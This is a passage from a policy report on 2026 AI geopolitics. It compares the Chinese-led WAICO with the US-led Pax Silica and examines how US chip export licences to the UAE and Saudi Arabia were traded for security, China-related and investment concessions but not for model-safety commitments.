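| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue, 2026 | Forty experts on the panel; the Dialogue is open to all UN members | | No; the panel reports and the Dialogue discusses |
| Call for Control, September 2026 (at launch) | 20 states and the European Commission, including the UAE, Bahrain, Singapore, Kazakhstan, Kenya and Türkiye | India, South Korea, Saudi Arabia, France, Japan, Britain, United States, China | No |
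| Paris Call, November 2026 | Six states, including Bahrain and France, and ten companies | All four states, United States, China, Google, Meta | No sanctions; signatories promise to follow standards that national authorities set or recognise |

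## Must they choose between American and Chinese groupings?

The United States and China both signed the New Delhi Declaration, but each has also built its own grouping. China hosts the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body in Shanghai with 38 founding members. The United States leads Pax Silica, a coalition of 24 signatories that want to protect the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and chips to data centres. *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in August 2026 American officials were drafting a letter to tell 35 countries that they could not belong to both camps.

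Kazakhstan already belonged to both the American and Chinese groupings. The UAE, India and South Korea have joined only the American one, and Saudi Arabia is on neither membership list.

### The organisation in Shanghai

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the new body in July 2025. Representatives of 29 states signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). The organisation is outside the UN system (Caixin Global, 2026), but UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the ceremony. He told the conference the next day that "every nation needs a seat at the table", according to KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

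*World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries*, published by the car website Supercar Blondie, gives a full list of the founders. The list fits the regional totals that Stan (2026), in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, took from Reuters: ten African states, twelve Asian ones, and a remainder that includes Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Venezuela and Brazil. Indonesia, Pakistan, Malaysia, Kenya and South Africa are also founders. Oman is the only Gulf monarchy on the list. The UAE, Saudi Arabia, India and South Korea are absent.

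Eight more states (Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam) signed on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). That makes 37 named members, one short of the official total. None of the four states is among the 37.

Joining is easy. Any sovereign state may apply, according to PolicyCN's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai*, and several of the July latecomers sent their ambassador in China to sign. States ratify the agreement at home afterwards. China was the first of the 38 to do so; its legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, according to the published text of its decision. The organisation was then still preparing to become fully operational, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026).

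WAICO's two main organs will be a Council, which takes decisions, and a Secretariat, which carries them out, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. The Council can also admit observers, which would let a government follow the work without joining. The RCC, a post-Soviet communications body six of whose members signed, lists the main functions in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) as harmonising technical standards, making different countries' systems work together, and supporting open-source AI. India's World adds training for developing countries and coordination with the UN.

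Financial Express' *What is WAICO?* reports that at the launch, Xi Jinping promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI training courses and seminars over five years. If China divided them equally among the 37 other members, each would get about 27 a year. He also promised centres for applying AI, in partnership with regional bodies. aicentral's *China Plants The Flag* lists the African Union, the Arab League, the South-East Asian bloc ASEAN, BRICS and the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation among the partners, and mentions a plan to deploy a Chinese weather-prediction system in thirty countries.

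Xi offered the training to developing countries in general, so a state does not have to join WAICO to benefit. India belongs to BRICS and the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, and the UAE to BRICS and the Arab League, so both may be able to use the new centres without joining WAICO. They would then lose less by staying out.

Some members seem to want what the organisation is offering. Uzbekistan's government said it hoped to attract technology, expertise and foreign partners, according to Trend's *Uzbekistan becomes co-founder of World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Other international bodies had left room for such an offer. A June 2026 academic study of fifteen AI governance bodies, described by aicentral, found that none of the eight Western or like-minded ones put development at the centre of its work. China also tells these governments that they may choose their own path. In a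 position paper on cyber governance published a week after the signing, it called on countries to respect each other's "digital sovereignty", as Stanciuc reports. Governments that want sovereign AI will like that phrase, although they could equally use it to refuse outside inspections.

### Pax Silica and the American package

Pax Silica began with a meeting in Washington in December 2025. According to KBS World's *Pax Silica*, Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea attended and signed a declaration, while the UAE and the Netherlands attended but did not sign. The signatories agreed to work together on semiconductors, mineral processing, data infrastructure and software and, in a provision clearly aimed at China, to protect private investment from dumping and overproduction.

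India joined Pax Silica in February 2026, the month it hosted the AI summit. By 25 June the UAE, Qatar, Norway, Finland, Kazakhstan and the European Union had also joined, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). Chile, El Salvador and Panama bring the total to 24, the figure in Open Magazine's *India Joins US-Led Declaration to Secure AI Supply Chains Amid China Competition*. On 25 June, 35 countries also signed a declaration on "AI opportunity". Jacob Helberg, the American under-secretary of state who runs Pax Silica, said the declaration's idea was that governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction". The signatories may well be the 35 countries to which Washington was drafting its letter in August.

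On 15 November 2026 ten of the members signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. They were the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the UAE. Helberg expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to follow a week later.

The signatories agreed that they want to protect sensitive technology, which covers goods, software, materials and knowledge, and critical infrastructure, such as ports, power systems and communications networks. According to Tseng (2026), in *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact*, a technology is sensitive if "hostile actors" who stole or acquired it would gain a meaningful military or intelligence advantage, or undue economic leverage. The signatories also stressed cooperation in enforcing each country's own rules against "undue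 access, influence, or control", according to the text in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026).

They will set up working groups, and the State Department has proposed five:

- policies that favour innovation
- adoption of AI in important sectors
- cooperation on supply chains
- safe harbours and security hubs for supply chains
- security and resilience

Because of an executive order in September, the American texts use the term "super intelligence" where everyone else uses "artificial intelligence". A footnote records that some signatories prefer the usual term.

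The declaration commits India to little that a court or a trading partner could enforce. Its government has accepted a common definition and agreed to attend working groups. The cooperation on enforcement probably matters most in practice. On the day of the signing, the US Commerce Department issued a rule meant to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centres in third countries. An Indian or Emirati official who has signed will find it harder to refuse when Washington asks for help applying such a rule. The State Department's announcement includes no promise of chips in exchange.

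The American AI Exports Program is the commercial side of the same policy. Donald Trump created it in July 2025 with an executive order, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*. Under the order, groups of companies design packages containing every layer a customer needs: chips and servers, cloud services and networks, data systems, models and their security measures, and applications for uses such as medicine or farming. The companies name the countries they want to sell to and the federal help they need. If the Commerce Department selects a package, the government can support it with loans, guarantees and diplomacy. The companies must still comply with export controls.

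The administration's AI Action Plan, published on the same day, adds standards to the list of exports. A health ministry that buys the whole package also gets its data formats, security procedures and whatever tests the supplier ran on the model. Replacing one layer later is difficult if the others depend on it. The American programme can therefore spread standards through sales, without a treaty, which may be faster than harmonising them through a council of states, as WAICO's members want to do. The package is less attractive to a state like the UAE or South Korea that is paying for its own models and mainly needs the chips.

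### How far states have chosen

*WAICO confronts Pax Silica* (Shkurti Özdemir, 2026) argues that states are managing their dependence on others, from minerals to legal norms, rather than really choosing sides. The membership lists only partly support this.

| State | WAICO | Pax Silica | San Francisco Declaration (15 November 2026) | Call for Control (September 2026, at launch) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
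| UAE | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Saudi Arabia | No | No | No | No |
| India | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| South Korea | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Singapore | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Kazakhstan | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Kenya | Yes | No | No | Yes |

Of the 24 Pax Silica members, counting the United States and the European Union, only Kazakhstan is among the 37 named members of WAICO, the Shanghai body. This small overlap supports the view that states must pick a side, and it is better evidence than the speeches about cooperation that leaders made at both launches.

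Kazakhstan was a Pax Silica member by 25 June and signed in Shanghai three weeks later. Its president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, said there that WAICO could become a leading international institution for AI. He signed the Call for Control in September. Open Magazine still counted Kazakhstan as a Pax Silica member in mid-November, three months after the report of the American letter, so Washington had apparently not carried out any threat. Kazakhstan has minerals that the American grouping wants and a long border with China. It would lose less by annoying American officials because it has no project like the five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. Its absence from the San Francisco signing proves little, since most of the other members did not sign either.

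The UAE has more at stake and has been more careful. It attended the first Pax Silica meeting without signing, then joined within about six months and was among the first to sign in San Francisco. It has stayed out of WAICO but has other ties to China. Both countries belong to BRICS, and in 2025 MBZUAI built its K2 Think reasoning model on Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The UAE also signed the Call for Control, despite Trump's hostility to such schemes. Emirati officials have therefore sided with the United States on chips, where they have no good alternative, and kept more freedom on other matters.

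India's choices look similar. It joined Pax Silica in February but did not join WAICO in July. An opinion article, The Week's *The geopolitics of AI* (2026), suggests that security concerns were one reason India stayed out, and warns that it could lose influence over AI rules because many of its BRICS partners joined. The risk seems modest for now, because the Council in Shanghai has yet to adopt any rules and India could ask for observer status.

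Saudi Arabia's absence from both lists is harder to explain. One guess is that it sees little need for a second channel to Washington, because its agreement to buy Nvidia chips predates Pax Silica by seven months. Like that agreement, the arrangements that matter most to these programmes are between two governments, or between a government and a company.

South-East Asian countries do not divide clearly between the two powers. Seven of ASEAN's eleven members have signed up to the Chinese grouping in Shanghai, including Vietnam and Brunei, which waited two weeks before signing. Singapore and the Philippines are in Pax Silica, the American grouping, and Thailand and Timor-Leste are in neither. The Business Times' *What the new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization means for businesses* attributes the founders' different decisions to development needs, regulatory priorities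 and technology partnerships.

Financial Express reports that analysts who spoke to Reuters divide power over AI into four layers: chips, the ability to train models, access to finished models, and influence over standards. A state can depend on a different country for each. It also has good reason to spread its dependence, as the United States showed in June 2026 when it applied export controls to two of Anthropic's newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. A ministry that had built its services on either model would have wanted a replacement from another country. Chinese open-weight models are the obvious candidates, and a state can download them without joining any grouping.

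Joining both groupings works when a state can find a second supplier. It works badly for the most advanced chips, and the states with the largest data-centre plans have not relied on it. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that middle powers can preserve some freedom of action if they act collectively. Neither grouping helps them much with this, because a superpower leads each one.

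### What the groupings ask about the safety of models

Neither grouping is known to require members to test models for dangerous capabilities. WAICO's aims include the word "safe", and RCC lists promoting "safe, ethical, and trustworthy" AI among its objectives. But neither RCC nor the Chinese foreign ministry mentions a duty to evaluate models, report incidents or delay a release. In November, a Chinese spokesman describing WAICO's priorities spoke of practical cooperation and training for the Global South (Xinhua, 2026).

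Pax Silica's members talk a great deal about security, which is different from safety. Israel National News' *Israel signs landmark US-led agreement to protect critical AI technologies* describes preventing leaks of sensitive knowledge as a central objective of the San Francisco text. Security rules keep thieves and hostile governments away from models and chips, while safety rules cover what a model will do for the people who are allowed to use it. If a model can teach an amateur to culture a dangerous virus, locking the data centre makes the model harder to steal but doesn't stop a paying customer from using it for that purpose. Security still helps with safety, because a thief who takes the weights can remove the safeguards.

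The proposed working group on security and resilience could widen its scope to include dangerous capabilities. Its members would know how to discuss them, since Britain, Japan, Singapore and South Korea all have public institutes that test models. But this is unlikely while Helberg is in charge, given his remark about restriction.

Rival groupings could weaken common rules by setting different standards. Suppose WAICO's Council adopted a safety test that covered only reliability and banned content, while other governments tested whether models would help someone make biological weapons. A developer in Jakarta could then hold a certificate that was almost useless in Seoul, and developers would have a reason to seek out the easier test. Officials could also come to treat any proposal from Shanghai as Chinese, or any from Washington as American, and reject good ones because of where they came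 from. Mao Ning, a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman, has already criticised the San Francisco signatories for "forming exclusive groupings".

On the other hand, many of WAICO's members had made few promises about dangerous models before. Of the 37 members, only Indonesia and Kenya agreed to the 2024 Seoul Ministerial Statement, with its promise of risk thresholds. Laos, Lesotho and Mozambique are unlikely to host a frontier developer soon, but people there will use the models, and Brazil and Indonesia are large enough markets to influence what companies sell. A council that these states attend regularly could adopt a basic testing standard for all of them, which would be much quicker than persuading each separately. The standard would also need the agreement of China, whose companies make the strongest open-weight models.

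I think the second argument is currently better than the first, but only because there are so few common rules to weaken. WAICO has done nothing for safety yet. It will be useful to see whether its first technical standards cover dangerous capabilities and whether it accepts test results from institutes elsewhere.

States that signed the Call for Control are well placed to ask for both. Kazakhstan, Kenya and South Africa belong to WAICO, while Norway, Finland, Singapore and the UAE belong to Pax Silica. The signatories have already agreed on mandatory testing and could propose the same wording in each grouping. The American letter would make this harder, since Kazakhstan is the only signatory that can speak in both.

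## What has the United States obtained in return for AI chips?

Since 2023 American officials have used their power over chip exports to get concessions from the Gulf, mostly from the UAE. The Emirati AI company G42 has cut back its business in China and offered to let the US government see who uses its chips, and it may have to become an American company by April 2027. The Emirati government has promised very large investments. None of the published terms requires anyone to test a model for dangerous capabilities.

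### How a chip export licence works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, controls exports of advanced chips. The exporter, which may be Nvidia, a server maker or a cloud company such as Microsoft, applies for a licence and names the buyer and the end users. BIS can refuse, approve, or approve on conditions, for example that the buyer reports regularly on where the chips are. It often announces in advance that it will apply a presumption of approval, meaning an exporter can expect a licence unless officials find a problem, or a presumption of denial, meaning it will nearly always refuse.

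Whether a sale needs a licence depends partly on the chip and partly on its destination. BIS rates chips by total processing performance, which combines the number of operations a chip performs per second with their numerical precision. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip of the previous generation, scores about 16,000. BIS also sorts countries into groups, including A:5 for close allies, D:4 for countries that raise concerns about missile technology, and D:5 for countries under an American arms embargo, such as China. A company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country needs a licence wherever it operates, as BIS confirmed in guidance of May 2026, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring. The controls still apply after delivery, so an Emirati company may need American permission to resell its servers to a buyer in a neighbouring country.

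Washington's power to approve chip sales gives it a lot of influence because buyers have few alternatives. Nearly all of the Gulf's access to advanced chips depends on Nvidia, according to EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war* (2026). No rival matches Nvidia's Blackwell chips for training, and AMD and Qualcomm, the other American makers, need the same approvals, so a buyer who falls out with the US government can't solve the problem by switching to them.

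Buyers also have to keep seeking US licences as newer chips come out. Humain, the Saudi state's AI company, received approval for Blackwell chips in November 2025, and its October 2026 plan with Nvidia already includes the next generation, Vera Rubin, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). If Washington stopped issuing licences, a data centre that already had all its chips would keep running, but within a few years its owner would be training models on hardware that competitors had replaced. Washington therefore has much more leverage over a campus still under construction than over a fully equipped one.

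Finally, a small number of officials decide which licences to grant. *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk* (Hancock, 2026) reports that licensing is a matter for the executive branch and that Congress has little direct power over it. Some legislators want more, and in November 2026 the Senate Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, and the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, John Moolenaar, both called for chip controls in new legislation. President Trump also has other means of pressure. That month he threatened to tax American companies that build data centres overseas, according to The National's *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity for the Gulf* (2026). Such a tax could affect the American partners in Stargate UAE even if every chip were licensed.

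The law firm Miller & Chevalier (2026) observes that in 2025 and the first half of 2026 the US government increasingly used export controls for foreign policy, and less to respond to particular security concerns. The UAE's experience fits this pattern well.

### The UAE from 2023 to the first shipments

In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) revised those controls a year later, and from 17 November 2023 exporters also needed a licence for many other countries, including every country in group D:4, which the UAE belonged to. According to *The United Arab Emirates' AI Ambitions*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, Emirati officials accepted the security argument for the controls but were frustrated with how the United States applied them and with their country's classification.

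American officials were mainly worried about China. G42 had Huawei equipment in its AI infrastructure and did business in China, so chips sold to it might have ended up helping Chinese companies. SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft invests $1.5B in UAE-based AI company G42* (2024) cites a Bloomberg report that G42 reached an understanding with the Commerce Department in 2023 to scale back in China. In April 2024 Microsoft bought a minority stake in G42 for $1.5 billion, and its vice chair, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. The Financial Times reported that the deal had required negotiation with the Biden administration and that G42 had agreed to remove its Huawei hardware. American officials thus obtained a change of suppliers without publishing a rule.

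The investment came with an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, which, despite its name, is between two companies, G42 and Microsoft. Microsoft (2024) says the companies drafted it in close consultation with both governments, and describes it as a binding agreement to apply best practices for secure, trusted and responsible AI. The Abu Dhabi Media Office lists its subjects as cybersecurity, data protection, export controls and "responsible AI governance". The last of these could include tests for dangerous capabilities or mean little more than a corporate ethics policy.

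In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued a general rule for the whole world, the AI Diffusion Rule. It put countries into three groups:

- The United States and eighteen allies and partners, including South Korea, could get chips almost freely.
- Dozens of countries in the middle, including the UAE and India, had a national cap on computing power.
- Countries under an arms embargo, such as China and Russia, got nothing.

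Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) compares this to the Allies' rationing in the First World War. A company in the middle group could escape the cap by getting approved status from BIS, which would let it import more than six times as much computing power as its whole country otherwise could. To qualify, it had to re-examine its business with embargoed countries. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) describes an exemption for small orders, which allowed each buyer up to 26.9 million units of processing performance a year (roughly 1,700 H100s). The rule also restricted exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models.

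The Biden administration offered large clusters of chips to foreign buyers who agreed to specific "safety and security mitigations", according to FedScoop's *Biden administration unveils export controls on AI models, chips*. This is probably the closest the United States has come to requiring safety measures in a general chip rule, although the rule focused on keeping chips and model weights away from adversaries. Nvidia's head of government affairs, Ned Finkle, replied that the rule would do nothing for American security. Jason Oxman, who led a trade group for technology companies, asked the incoming Trump administration to withdraw it.

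On 13 May 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, but it formally rescinded the rule only in November 2026. The rule's caps on chip exports to a middle group of states never applied in practice, so each of those states had to make its own arrangements with Washington. This probably suited the UAE, which had more to offer than most.

Two days after that announcement, Trump was in Abu Dhabi. The United States and the UAE agreed on a framework for AI cooperation, announced the five-gigawatt campus, and reached a preliminary deal for the UAE to import hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips (Freifeld, 2026, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*). The UAE has also pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States, well over twice its annual economic output.

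The chips took much longer. In September 2025 the Commerce Department approved licences for Microsoft, which plans to spend $15.2 billion in the UAE between 2023 and 2029. The licences covered more than 60,000 Nvidia chips and came with safeguards that Microsoft called "stringent", according to Fortune (2025). G42 did not get permission until November, when it was allowed to buy the equivalent of 35,000 Nvidia GB300 Blackwell chips. Georgia Adamson of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, told a conference in early May 2026 that the government had approved only a fraction of the chips promised to G42 and that none had arrived. Broadband Breakfast's *Experts Weigh Risks of U.S.-Gulf Alliances in Global AI Race* (2026) reports that she saw this as a sign of hesitancy in Congress and the administration.

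Later that month the Emirati ambassador in Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, announced the first shipments. "The UAE is all-in on American tech," he said, according to The National. He added that his country was not hedging or diversifying.

### The rule of July 2026

On 10 July 2026 BIS moved the UAE from group D:4, and from a similar group for chemical and biological concerns, to group A:5. The UAE became the only member of A:5 that doesn't belong to any of the multilateral export control regimes, through which supplier countries agree on what to restrict. Israel and Saudi Arabia are not in A:5.

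BIS gave its reasons in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), citing military cooperation, the UAE's "key role" in the American campaign against Iran, more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States, and the country's system for controlling sensitive trade. A Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*, describes dozens of Emirati airstrikes, hundreds of intercepted missiles, and help in keeping oil moving through the Strait of Hormuz. Emirati officials had asked the Biden administration for better access to chips and asked the White House again after the war began. They pointed to India, which won better trade terms after becoming an American defence partner in 2016.

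The report also says that the UAE would now be treated like South Korea and India, which is only partly true for AI chips. Membership of A:5 would normally have ended the licence requirement, but BIS restored it for the UAE by name, with exceptions for a list of approved buyers.

| Buyer in the UAE | Needs a licence for advanced AI chips? | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No | State-owned companies, contractors and grantees don't count as agencies |
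| G42 and its cloud company Core42 | No | Approval expires on 6 April 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | No | No expiry date |
| MGX, Abu Dhabi's AI investment fund | Yes | BIS "intends to favorably review" applications |
| Other companies | Yes | They can ask to join the list; since November 2026, BIS presumes that it will approve their licences |

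The exemption applies only when the final recipient and every end user are on the list. Intermediaries don't have to be, according to a legal analysis on Mondaq. MBZUAI, the university that developed the K2 models, is not on the list by name. It probably counts as a government grantee, so the developer of the country's largest open model may still need a licence to buy chips itself.

Approved buyers avoid an application process that can take months. The Bureau of Industry and Security estimated that exporters would file about fifty fewer applications a year and save $950 in paperwork. Industry analysts told the Wall Street Journal that access to the chips could be worth billions.

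G42 and Core42 got the least secure approval on the list, which lasts 270 days. BIS said that if they "fail to become U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027, they will have to apply to keep their status. The Commerce Secretary would then have thirty days to decide, after consulting the Secretary of State and the national security adviser. The decision would be based on American national security and foreign policy, including the applicant's record of compliance.

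Nobody outside the government seems to know what becoming an American company would involve. Export control specialists told EnterpriseAM they had never seen such a clause. G42 might only have to incorporate in an American state, or it might have to sell a majority of its shares. It could also put its most sensitive operations under a separate American board.

The wording leaves BIS even more freedom than this suggests. The phrase about American companies appears only in BIS's introduction to the rule. The regulation itself doesn't mention nationality. Under it, the approval "shall automatically expire" on 6 April unless BIS gives notice otherwise. On a strict reading, officials can therefore extend the approval or let it expire on whatever grounds matter to them in April, whether or not G42 has become fully American.

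Emirati officials indicated before the rule came out that G42 planned to become mostly American-owned, according to the Wall Street Journal, and Bloomberg reported exploratory sale talks in September. But June Park, a political economist at Singapore Management University, expects Abu Dhabi to try to keep the approval without restructuring the company. She thinks the grey area will last as long as Washington sees commercial benefit and no evidence of risk.

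A sale would damage one of G42's main products. G42 offers governments in the Middle East and Africa "sovereign AI", computing power they can rent while keeping legal and political control over their data. An American company has to hand over data under an American warrant, even if the data is stored in Abu Dhabi. Andrew Leber, a political scientist at Tulane University, told EnterpriseAM that American ownership would "fatally compromise" the offer.

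According to EnterpriseAM, Washington may intend the deadline as a checkpoint in case technology leaks to China, as leverage in wider economic talks, or as a first step towards an American stake like the one the Trump administration took in Intel. The same deadline could serve all three purposes. But an expiry date alone could serve the first, so that purpose doesn't explain why anyone added the words about American companies.

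### The critics and Core42's reply

Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, called the rule corrupt and demanded that Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, and Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, testify about it. Four days before Trump's second inauguration, Sheikh Tahnoun, who controls G42, and others agreed to pay $500 million for 49% of World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company that the Trump family had recently started. Trump has since reported receiving $263 million from the sale. MGX used World Liberty's digital currency to pay for a $2 billion investment in Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange.

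Kessler told a House committee that he had not discussed Emirati chips with the Trump family or with World Liberty's executives, and described the change as one of the administration's most significant achievements. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026), originally a CNBC report, notes that the rule contains no evidence that the payments influenced it, though a rule would be unlikely to contain such evidence. The war explains the timing of the rule at least as well as the money does, because the Wall Street Journal's sources say the Emiratis made their successful request after the fighting began. The war is a weaker explanation for the sentence promising MGX favourable treatment.

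Other critics worry about security. Michael Sobolik, of the conservative Hudson Institute, argued that being a good partner against Iran doesn't show that the UAE can keep a data centre secure. A former Commerce Department official told Reuters that there would no longer be room for debate within the administration about companies like G42. Sceptical officials can use a licence application to object or add a condition, but for G42 they will not have that chance again until April 2027 unless BIS itself reopens the matter.

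In July, Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, rejected security critics' claim that the new status would lead his company to relax its precautions, saying that this "makes no sense". He said Core42 would keep building what he calls a regulated technology environment, which it designed with advice from Microsoft and the US government. The environment grew out of the 2024 assurance agreement and has physical and logical parts.

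The physical checks are meant to prevent diversion, in which someone takes chips out of the data centre and passes them to a buyer Washington hasn't approved. In February 2026 G42 announced that it intended to develop a stronger system. Jacob Helberg, who runs Pax Silica, told a congressional hearing that it would include "cryptographic tracking" (Combs 2026, *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work*). In such systems, each chip usually holds a secret key and uses it to sign a message when the operator requests proof of identity. A substitute or missing chip can't produce a valid signature. Guards and inventories are still necessary, since a valid signature doesn't by itself show where a chip is.

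The logical checks cover remote use of the chips. A Chinese company could rent a server in Abu Dhabi over the internet instead of smuggling one out, so the operator has to know who its customers are, who owns them, and which machines each account can reach. G42 agreed to verify its end users and to build what Helberg called a "common operating picture", meaning that American officials could see whether anyone was misusing its clusters.

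Al Kaissi's reply is convincing about G42's interests, since the company would be foolish to dismantle its controls nine months before officials review its approval. But Helberg described the February system as a voluntary pilot. A company that breaks a promise made under such a system may lose its next approval without necessarily breaking the law. If the promise were a condition of a licence, breaking it would be illegal.

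BIS closed part of this gap on 19 November 2026 with a rule on remote access that applies to data centres everywhere. An exporter now needs a licence to supply a data centre if the exporter knows the operator will provide Chinese companies, or others from embargoed countries, with more than 12 million units of processing performance. That is about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). If the data centre won't give enough information about its customers, BIS presumes that the exporter knew, as The Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) explains. Operators can't avoid the threshold by splitting the work between sites, because linked data centres count as one. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that renting through a company from another country doesn't avoid the threshold either, if that company is training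 models for a Chinese one.

The approved companies in the UAE have to comply as well. The threshold is low for an operator like G42, at about 2% of the number of chips in its first approval, and those chips are more powerful than H100s. It still leaves room for serious work. An H100 performs about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second at 16-bit precision, so 750 of them running at 40% of that speed would perform

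750 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4 = 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second.

In about three months, they could perform the roughly 2.4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations used to train the largest K2 Horizon model. Under this threshold, Chinese companies could therefore still train a decent model in the Gulf without a licence, but not one close to the frontier.

### Saudi Arabia's terms

Saudi Arabia's arrangement is simpler but gives it less freedom. On 19 November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, the same number as G42 (*Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*). Both companies had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", and BIS would monitor them (Pietsch 2025, *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*). The two had similar terms for eight months, until the July rule freed G42 from licences, which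 Humain still needs.

Humain plans to buy far more chips than the Commerce Department approved. Earlier on the day of the approval, it announced that it would buy 600,000 Nvidia chips, and the approval covers about 6% of that number. Semafor's *Video AI startup shifts compute to Saudi as AI chips arrive* gives a lower figure of 400,000 over four years, which would still require more than ten approvals of that size. Humain wants over six gigawatts of data centre capacity by 2034.

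In October 2026, Humain and Nvidia announced a project with about 27,000 chips and up to 84 megawatts of computing capacity. An unnamed American customer will take 50 of those megawatts. The first phase starts before the end of 2026, and large deployments follow from mid-2027. Humain also plans a 500-megawatt data centre with Elon Musk's company xAI. American customers make these projects easier to defend in Washington, because blocking the chip sales would also hurt an American company.

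Nobody has publicly asked Humain to become American. It has no exemption to lose, so it faces no deadline like 6 April. BIS can simply refuse its next application or leave it unanswered. *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia* (2026), by Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, treats both countries' approvals as part of a single "Compute Diplomacy". Soliman told Hancock that Nvidia's deals with G42 and Humain rest on agreements between governments and would survive trouble at Nvidia. That makes the Saudi supply fairly stable for now but ties it to relations with one administration.

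### What the chips have bought

The known conditions fall under four heads. Some are legal duties, and others are promises that American officials asked for or praised.

| | UAE | Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|
| Diversion | Security and reporting duties on the licences of 2025; chip tracking and user checks that G42 offered voluntarily; licence-free chips only for approved end users; an American export control officer in the country | Security and reporting duties on Humain's approval |
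| Ties to China | G42 scaled back in China and reportedly agreed to remove Huawei hardware; data centres need permission to serve Chinese companies above the November 2026 threshold | The same threshold |
| Investment | A pledge of $1.4 trillion in the United States; possible American ownership of G42 | No published link to the chip approval |
| Model safety | "Responsible AI" wording in the 2024 agreement between G42 and Microsoft | None published |

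The United States has gained the most on issues involving China. G42 changed its hardware and its business before it received any of the chips in the 2025 agreement. Helberg told Congress that when the United States raises concerns about Emirati transactions involving China, the UAE works to address them. However, the published conditions concern equipment, customers and owners, and they did not stop MBZUAI from building K2 Think on a Chinese model.

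The investment is harder to assess because a pledge of this size can include projects that investors would have paid for anyway, and Emiratis already had large holdings in the United States. Military help against Iran doesn't fit any of the four categories, but BIS listed it, and not the pledge, among its reasons for the July rule.

The United States has obtained almost nothing on model safety that the public can see. The July rule does not require anyone to test a model, report an incident or delay a release. The chip rules gave Washington no say in MBZUAI's decision to put the weights of K2 Horizon online that September. Microsoft, G42 and MBZUAI set up a Responsible AI Future Foundation in 2025, which supports research on ethical AI but can't stop a release.

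The checks against diversion help a little with safety, because a criminal group will find it harder to rent thousands of chips anonymously from a data centre that verifies its customers' identities. But an approved company could pass all of these checks and still train a dangerous model and publish its weights.

BIS can regulate how chips are used long after delivery. Under November's remote access rule, a data centre needs a new authorisation if it starts using its existing chips to serve Chinese companies above the threshold, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. The rule weakens the argument that export licences are the wrong tool because they cover the sale of hardware and models come later. BIS could use the same method to require tests before a large training run or a release, although officials would have to define the tests and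 find people to check the results.

In January 2026, BIS published detailed terms for selling the H200, a less powerful chip, to China. According to the Federal Register, shipments of each product to China cannot exceed half of what American customers buy, and the Chinese recipient has to screen its own remote users. By contrast, the security duties on the Gulf licences are known mostly from general descriptions such as "rigorous" and "stringent", so a neighbouring government can't tell whether they include anything about models.

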